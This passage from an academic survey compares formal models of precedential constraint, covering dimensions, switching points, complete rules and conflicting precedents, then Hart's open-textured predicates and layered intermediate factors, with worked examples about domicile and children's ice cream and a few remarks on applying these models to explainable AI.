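The drawback is that someone has to set the switching points for all cases in advance, and Prakken doubts that this is practical. If a taxpayer with 30 months and 60% was found to have changed domicile, both figures may favour change, or one may count for it and the other against. Which is right often depends on the context, and Rissland and Ashley thought the judge should decide, not the person building the system. Horty's magnitude factors raise the same difficulty to a lesser extent. They belong to individual decisions, so nobody has to fix them for the whole dimension, but someone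 still has to find the reference values and the favoured sides in what the court wrote.

Bench-Capon and Atkinson also object that Rigoni's model can't handle trade-offs between dimensions. Prakken, defending his own model and Horty's result model, replies that a model of constraint doesn't have to represent trade-offs, because they belong to arguments about cases that precedent leaves open. This reply doesn't help Rigoni much, because his switching points affect which cases are open, and if income trades off against length of stay, no single switching point for income will suit both short and long stays.

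### Using only the orderings

Prakken's alternative drops the question of which side a value favours. It needs only the orderings, and it is usually obvious that a longer stay supports change more than a shorter one does. A court's rule sets thresholds on one or more dimensions, each at most as favourable to the winner as the actual value. The model requires a decision for $s$ in a new situation $Y$ if and only if $s$ won some precedent whose rule satisfies

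$p \leq^s Y(d)$ for every threshold $p$ that the rule sets on a dimension $d$.

The precedent's rule covers only months away, and both taxpayers were away for more than 12, so under the model both must get a change, regardless of income.

Prakken concedes that this is coarse. A court might well see the drop from 60% to 50% as grounds for an exception, but the model cannot represent this. It would also make no difference in the model if a new taxpayer had kept their house, although the taxpayer in the precedent had given theirs up. Rigoni's model can treat keeping the house as a factor for no change, which lets the court distinguish the precedent.

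Prakken also needs a condition to keep rules from conflicting. A court may not adopt a rule if there is any possible situation in which the case base would then require both outcomes. Once a court has held that 12 months is enough for a change, no later court may find against a change on income alone. Even if the taxpayer before it was away for six months and earned 5% of their income abroad, the rule "5% or less" would conflict with the 12-month rule for someone with 24 months and 5%. So when a court cites a single dimension, no other dimension can provide an exception to its rule. This gives the stated reason plenty of force but removes much of the freedom to distinguish that the reason model was meant to explain.

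Prakken considers two ways of loosening the model. The first lets any value on an unmentioned dimension justify an exception. A court could then refuse a change because the taxpayer earned *more* abroad than the one in the precedent, which is absurd. The second lets only less favourable values justify an exception. This gives the same results as another model Prakken describes, where every rule is *complete* and sets a threshold on every dimension. Under the complete rule "12 months and 60%", the taxpayer who earned 75% abroad must get a change, and the case of the taxpayer who earned 50% abroad is open. Applying Horty's revised ordering to each magnitude factor separately also gives these results. For future work, Prakken suggests letting people record which side a value favours where this is clear, without requiring it everywhere.

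Thölke finds complete rules much easier to apply than Horty's revised ordering, and points out that they can record a trade-off. Suppose a court rejects a would-be dog owner under a rule that covers flats of up to 80 square metres, incomes of up to 1,000, regular or shift work, and experience with pets up to owning a cat. Having owned a cat counts in the applicant's favour, but the rule includes it because the court thinks even this much experience does not make up for a small flat and a low income. However, a complete rule requires the court to take a position on every dimension, including any that nobody argued about.

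The table shows each model's result for the two taxpayers when the precedent court said "at least 12 months". The results for complete rules assume that the court's income threshold was the actual 60%.

| Model | 24 months, 75% | 24 months, 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Result model and unrepaired reason model | Open | Open |
| Separated rules | Change required | Open |
| Acceptable rules | Depends on the salient values | Depends on the salient values |
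| Revised ordering, as the Vienna theses define it | Open | Open |
| Revised ordering, applied to each magnitude factor | Change required | Open |
| Switching points, with 12 months favouring change | Change required | Open only if 50% favours no change |
| Complete rules | Change required | Open |
| Rules that may leave dimensions out | Change required | Change required |

### Conflicting precedents and graded outcomes

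All these proposals assume that the precedents are consistent and that a case has only two possible outcomes. Thölke wants a model that could guide AI systems using past human decisions, where neither assumption is reliable. For example, if a childcare robot learns from the decisions of parents in several families, some of those decisions will almost certainly conflict.

To handle conflicting precedents, Thölke draws on Canavotto's generalisation of the factor model. When either outcome of a new case would follow one precedent and contradict another, Canavotto's version permits both outcomes. It forbids a decision only if that decision would create an inconsistency that the case base doesn't already contain. Thölke notes that one might also count the precedents on each side to find a preferred outcome.

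For graded outcomes, Thölke adapts a result model by van Woerkom and colleagues in which the outcome is itself a dimension, such as the amount of bail. A precedent then limits the amount in later cases instead of deciding for one side. The earlier amount is a minimum if the new situation favours higher bail at least as strongly on every dimension, and a maximum if it favours lower bail at least as strongly on every dimension. Because cases in a result model contain no rules, a court's stated reason plays no part in setting the limit.

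## Open-textured predicates and layers of concepts

Horty's models so far start from an agreed description of the case. Nobody disputes that the defendant deceived the plaintiff or that the taxpayer was away for 24 months, and the court only has to decide which reasons matter more. But people often argue about whether a word applies.

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term *open texture* for this in 1945. He observed that most empirical concepts "are not delimited in all possible directions" (quoted in University of Maryland's *Philosophy Work in Progress*, 2022). Kendrick, in *The Dynamics of Open Texture*, defines the term more exactly. A predicate $F$ is open-textured if, for some object $a$, neither the facts about how people use $F$ nor any non-linguistic facts determine whether $a$ is $F$.

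The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the standard example of an open-textured predicate in 1958. A rule forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Someone could know everything about how roller skates work and still not know whether they count as vehicles under the rule.

Kendrick points out that a speaker can use the sentence "a scooter is a vehicle" to tell someone about scooters, or to tell someone who already knows about scooters how people around here use the word "vehicle". A court that rules on whether a scooter is a vehicle does something like the second, except that its ruling also binds other courts.

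### Rulings on a word as precedents

Horty proposes that rulings on whether something is a "vehicle" work like other precedents. The two sides are "vehicle" and "not a vehicle", and in each ruling the court ranks reasons for applying the word against reasons for not applying it.

Heydari and Leowald (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, illustrate the proposal with Hart's park. Suppose a court has held that a moped is a vehicle because it has a motor and can reach speeds dangerous to pedestrians, even though people ride mopeds for recreation. A later court must then call a motorised scooter a vehicle if it presents the same danger and people also ride it for recreation. An ambulance has an emergency function, which the moped court never weighed, so a court deciding whether an ambulance is a vehicle may rule either way, and its ruling will extend the ranking.

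They add that the moped precedent forbids a court from calling a child's tricycle a vehicle, since the only reason present is recreational use, which counts against calling it one. The outcome is right, but it doesn't depend on the precedent, because a court with no precedents would also have no reason to call the tricycle a vehicle.

Hart thought that a general word has a core of settled meaning, surrounded by a penumbra where judges have to use discretion. On Horty's account, a court doesn't need the core, because the ranking determines whether the court is required, permitted or forbidden to apply the word. Heydari and Leowald expect the penumbra to shrink as rulings accumulate. It should shrink for combinations of reasons that courts have already encountered, but a new kind of object can always introduce a new reason, as the ambulance does, so the penumbra may never disappear.

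### Justifying a decision step by step

The reasons for applying an open-textured predicate are often open-textured themselves. For example, "dangerous to pedestrians" could be a reason to classify something as a "vehicle", but it is hardly clearer than "vehicle". Canavotto and Horty therefore extended the reason model to layers of such concepts in *Reasoning with hierarchies of open-textured predicates* (2023), and defended the extension later that year in *The Importance of Intermediate Factors*.

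*Base-level factors*, whose application nobody disputes, are at the bottom of a hierarchy. *Intermediate factors*, whose application people can dispute, are in the middle. *Issues*, which include the outcome itself, are at the top. Once a court has resolved the issues, the outcome follows by ordinary logic. In trade-secrets law, for example, the fact that outsiders do not know some information bears on whether it is valuable, and its value bears on whether it is a trade secret.

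A court works up through the layers of concepts, deciding at each step whether a concept applies and giving a reason that consists of base-level factors or concepts it has already applied. In the model, each step is a small case with its own ranking, and a later decision must be consistent with the rankings from every step.

In Canavotto and Horty's main example, two parents, Jack and Jo, decide when their children, Emma and Max, can have ice cream, and each parent respects the other's decisions as precedents. They agree that good behaviour at home counts in favour of ice cream and misbehaviour at school counts against it. Behaving at home depends on having a tidy room. Folded clothes and a made bed count towards a tidy room, and toys thrown on the floor count against it. Inattention in class and interrupting the teacher count as misbehaviour at school, while turning in homework counts against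 a finding of misbehaviour.

Emma asks Jo for ice cream. She has folded her clothes and turned in her homework, but she has also thrown her toys on the floor and been inattentive in class. Jo says yes and justifies her decision in four steps.

| Jo's finding | Her reason | What she ranked below it |
|---|---|---|
| Emma tidied her room | She folded her clothes | She threw toys on the floor |
| Emma behaved at home | She tidied her room | Nothing |
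| Emma misbehaved at school | She was inattentive in class | She turned in her homework |
| Emma can have ice cream | She behaved at home | She misbehaved at school |

Max, who has made his bed but interrupted his teacher, then asks Jack for ice cream. Nothing counts against finding that Max tidied his room, and so behaved at home, or that he misbehaved at school. To refuse, Jack would have to rank misbehaving at school above behaving at home, but Jo has already ranked them the other way. The layered model therefore requires Jack to say yes, even though Max and Emma share no base-level factors.

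### What changes when the layers are removed

One might think that intermediate factors only help a court to organise its thoughts, and that everyone can forget them once the court has reached its decision. Canavotto and Horty compare this to Goodhart's view of precedent. To test the idea, they define a way of *flattening* a layered decision:

1. Remove the intermediate factors and link each base-level factor directly to the outcome it favours. A factor favours an outcome if a chain of supporting links leads from one to the other.
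2. Replace the reason for the final decision with the base-level factors in the case that favour that reason.
3. Keep the facts and the outcome as they were.

Jo's final reason was that Emma behaved at home, and the only base-level factor behind it was the folded clothes. So the flattened decision is that Emma can have ice cream because she folded her clothes, despite the toys and the inattention. In symbols,

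$\{\text{threw toys, inattentive}\} < \{\text{folded clothes}\}$.

This ranking doesn't include making a bed or interrupting a teacher. Jack can therefore refuse Max's request on the ground that Max interrupted his teacher, ranking that above making the bed, without contradicting Jo. Flattening has removed both Jo's judgement that home matters more than school and the description under which the two children were alike.

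It would be natural to guess that flattening can only weaken a precedent. But Canavotto and Horty also found cases where it creates a constraint that was not there before. Suppose instead that Emma folded her clothes, turned in her homework and was inattentive in class. This time Jo finds that Emma behaved at school, because the homework outweighs the inattention. Emma also tidied her room and so behaved at home, and Jo lets her have ice cream for that reason. (This has to be a separate story. In the earlier one Jo ranked inattention above homework, so the two decisions together would be inconsistent.)

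Max then asks for ice cream. He has folded his clothes, but he was inattentive and didn't turn in any homework. In the layered model, Max behaved at home but misbehaved at school. Jo found no misbehaviour in Emma's case, so she didn't have to weigh good behaviour at home against misbehaviour at school, and Jack is free to decide either way.

After flattening, Jo's decision is that Emma could have ice cream because she folded her clothes, despite being inattentive, which ranks {folded clothes} above {inattentive}. Those are the only two factors in Max's case, so under the flattened model Jack must say yes. Homework no longer appears in the ranking because no chain of supporting links leads from it to ice cream.

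### Whether intermediate factors can bind

The two versions of the model thus disagree in both directions. Bench-Capon (2023), in *A Note on Hierarchical Constraints*, sides with base-level factors. He accepts that issues can bind, because statutes and leading precedents state them and judges have to resolve them. But he argues that intermediate factors are not part of the law. Analysts devised them to describe how judges had reasoned, and nothing suggests that judges use or would acknowledge them. CATO included them so that students could argue that one factor substitutes for another or cancels it out, and later programs in the same tradition left them out.

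Canavotto and Horty do not contest this as a description of trade-secrets law, where they claim no expertise. They reply that their ideas should also be useful elsewhere, for instance in ethics for AI and in explainable AI. Outside law, people very often agree about intermediate concepts. Most parents would accept that making the bed is part of tidying a room. Decisions about concepts have little force where people disagree on those concepts, but the same is true of base-level factors. Canavotto and Horty also argue that the concept of tidying the room explains why folding clothes and making the bed can substitute for each other in an argument, since both help to tidy the room.

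These replies seem to show that intermediate factors can bind people who share them, but they don't address Bench-Capon's other objection. *The Role of Intermediate Factors in Explaining Precedential Constraint* (Bench-Capon 2023) argues that two factors can establish the same concept with different strength. Interrupting a teacher may be much worse than not paying attention, although both are misbehaviour at school. Jo decided that folding clothes made up for not paying attention, but she never considered whether making the bed makes up for interrupting a teacher.

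He illustrates this with two real cases, *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery* and *MBL v. Diekman*. The plaintiff had taken security measures in both. In *Mason*, others could have reverse-engineered the information, and the plaintiff won. In *MBL*, competitors already knew the information, and the defendant won. If security measures count as "protection", and reverse-engineerability and competitors' knowledge both count as "availability", then *Mason* ranks protection above availability and *MBL* should have gone to the plaintiff. In Bench-Capon's view, the judges were asking whether the protection was sufficient given how available the information was. They could answer that only by looking at the base-level factors.

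This counterexample is weaker than it looks, because Bench-Capon chose the two intermediate factors himself to illustrate the problem, and Canavotto and Horty already accept that a hierarchy has little force if the courts don't acknowledge it. If the *Mason* court had said outright that protection matters more than availability, the *MBL* decision would look more like a departure from precedent. Still, the example shows that an analyst's grouping can easily commit a court to something it never decided.

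Bench-Capon also argues more generally that a ranking of intermediate factors is safe only if all the factors grouped under each concept are equally strong, which nobody can know until courts have decided the relevant combinations. If Jack does give Max ice cream, for example, he ranks making the bed above interrupting the teacher, and people making later decisions can cite that ranking directly. The higher-level ranking is therefore no longer needed by the time anyone can rely on it.

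This is not decisive, because the reason model already allows a court's stated reason to settle more than the court actually compared. In the trade-secrets example, the ruling that deception sufficed also covered plaintiffs without security measures. Jo's statement about home and school is much broader, and a careful parent might avoid making it. But if she does make it, it is hard to see why it should have no weight.

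Much then depends on what Jo said. Prakken and van Woerkom (2025), in *Defending the Hierarchical Result Models of Precedential Constraint*, quote Bench-Capon's own observation that she might justify her decision by citing the folded clothes, the good behaviour at home, or both. If she cites both, it is unclear which ranking she intends. Courts often leave their grounds equally unclear, and later judges have to work them out.

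Bench-Capon keeps intermediate factors for explaining decisions. Telling the losing side that security measures outweighed reverse-engineering explains little unless it also learns that the dispute was about whether the protection was adequate. He calls the judgement about adequacy a crucial step in the decision, perhaps *the* crucial step. This is in slight tension with denying it any force as precedent, since the reason model was meant to make the court's reasons binding.

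### Homework as an enabler

On the reverse case, where flattening adds a constraint, Bench-Capon blames the flattening. Jo never compared folded clothes with inattention, because the homework had already neutralised the inattention. He thinks her flattened reason should therefore include both the clothes and the homework:

$\{\text{inattentive}\} < \{\text{folded clothes, homework}\}$.

Max has not turned in any homework, so this ranking leaves Jack free to refuse. If Jack says yes, his decision, not Jo's, will establish that folded clothes outweigh inattention.

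Canavotto and Horty answer that homework was not part of Jo's reason for giving Emma ice cream. Parents expect children to turn in their homework and don't give treats for it, though they may withhold a treat if it isn't done. They call the homework an *enabler*, a term from the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, because it allows the folded clothes to support ice cream without itself being a reason for ice cream. On this view, the flattening correctly omits the homework.

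But they acknowledge that this defence creates a problem for the flat reason model, which cannot distinguish reasons from enablers. Once the homework is removed, the folded clothes outrank the inattention whether or not the child did any homework, so on this model Max is owed ice cream. They suggest adding the distinction to the model and leave open whether anyone can define enablers precisely.

Which side is right about homework makes no difference to Max's request, because "given the homework, folded clothes are enough" is logically equivalent to "the homework and the folded clothes are together enough", and neither statement applies to a child who did not turn in homework. It does matter for a child who turned in homework and did nothing else. If homework is an ordinary factor in favour of ice cream, a parent may grant that child's request on that ground alone, but if it is only an enabler,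 the parent has no reason to grant it, since there is no other factor to enable. Bench-Capon agrees that homework did not itself provide a reason for ice cream in Emma's case, but he infers this from the layered hierarchy. So both sides need the layers to work out what the flat reason should be, even though Bench-Capon wants only the flat reason to bind.

### Layers in the result model

Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2023) developed a layered version of the result model at the same time, in *Hierarchical Precedential Constraint*. They wanted to use precedent to explain the outputs of AI systems, treating training examples as past decisions. Existing models went straight from the precedents to an outcome, but the group wanted explanations that pass through intermediate concepts.

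Their model lets a case base $\Gamma$ force a concept $p$ in a new situation $Y$. Say that a concept holds in $Y$ if someone has already found that it applies there or if $\Gamma$ forces it. Then $\Gamma$ forces an abstract concept $p$ in $Y$ if $p$ applied in some precedent $X$ and

- every factor that supports $p$ and applied in $X$ also holds in $Y$;
- every factor that counts against $p$ and holds in $Y$ also applied in $X$.

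This applies the ordinary result model at each layer, and different precedents can settle different steps. The new situation may also have gaps. In van Woerkom's bail example, a judge might assess the risk of reoffending before deciding, or might refuse bail because the defendant has weak ties to the community and has missed earlier trials, without assessing that risk.

Prakken and van Woerkom apply the model to Bench-Capon's version of the ice-cream story. In the precedent, a child folded some clothes, was inattentive and got ice cream. A second child made the bed and interrupted the teacher. The precedent does not force ice cream for the second child. It would force the finding "tidied the room" only if every factor that supported that finding in the precedent were present again, and the second child folded no clothes. The layered reason model, by contrast, would count the room as tidy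 because nothing suggests otherwise.

If a parent has already found that the second child tidied the room, however, the precedent forces ice cream, no matter how the room became tidy. Prakken and van Woerkom see nothing irrational in a parent who reasons that this child, like the other one, tidied the room and so should get the same treat. They also note that choosing base-level factors already involves choosing how abstractly to describe the facts.

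They concede that Canavotto and Horty's replies do not answer the objection about strength, and that the hierarchical result model cannot express differences in strength either. To express these differences, they turn to van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2023). *Hierarchical a Fortiori Reasoning with Dimensions* lets every concept in the hierarchy take a range of values, so that a precedent limits a concept's value instead of forcing the concept to apply.

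In the worked example, the first child scores 2 for behaviour at home and 3 for behaviour at school. The second child scores 3 at home, because making the bed leaves a room tidier than folding clothes does, and has no school score yet. The precedent requires the parents to give the second child ice cream only if that child does at least as well as the first both at home and at school. The second child meets the condition at home. At school, the precedent would guarantee a score of at least 3 only if the second child's conduct was no worse than the first's in any respect, but the second child interrupted the teacher, which is worse. The parents may therefore refuse. If the second child had only been inattentive, the precedent would have required them to agree.

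This gives Bench-Capon the outcome he wanted while keeping the intermediate concepts. But the score of 3 for behaviour at home does not come from the precedent. If the parents had left the second child's tidiness and home behaviour blank as well, the precedent would not have forced ice cream even for the inattentive child, since that child still folded no clothes. Somebody has to judge that a made bed is worth more than folded clothes, and Bench-Capon thinks only a decision can settle that kind of comparison.

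Prakken and van Woerkom's better argument is that base-level factors vary in strength too, just as intermediate factors do. A child can be more or less inattentive, and a defendant can bribe an employee by more or less questionable means. If varying in strength were enough to stop a concept from binding later decisions, base-level factors couldn't bind them either, and the flat model that Bench-Capon prefers would also fail.

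Their defence covers only the result model. Nobody has yet worked out a version of the layered reason model with dimensions, so Prakken and van Woerkom leave open whether Canavotto and Horty could answer the objection about strength in the same way. In *Rule-based Classifier Models*, Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2025) build on the layered reason model for another purpose, to add courts' rules to a formal model of a classifier.
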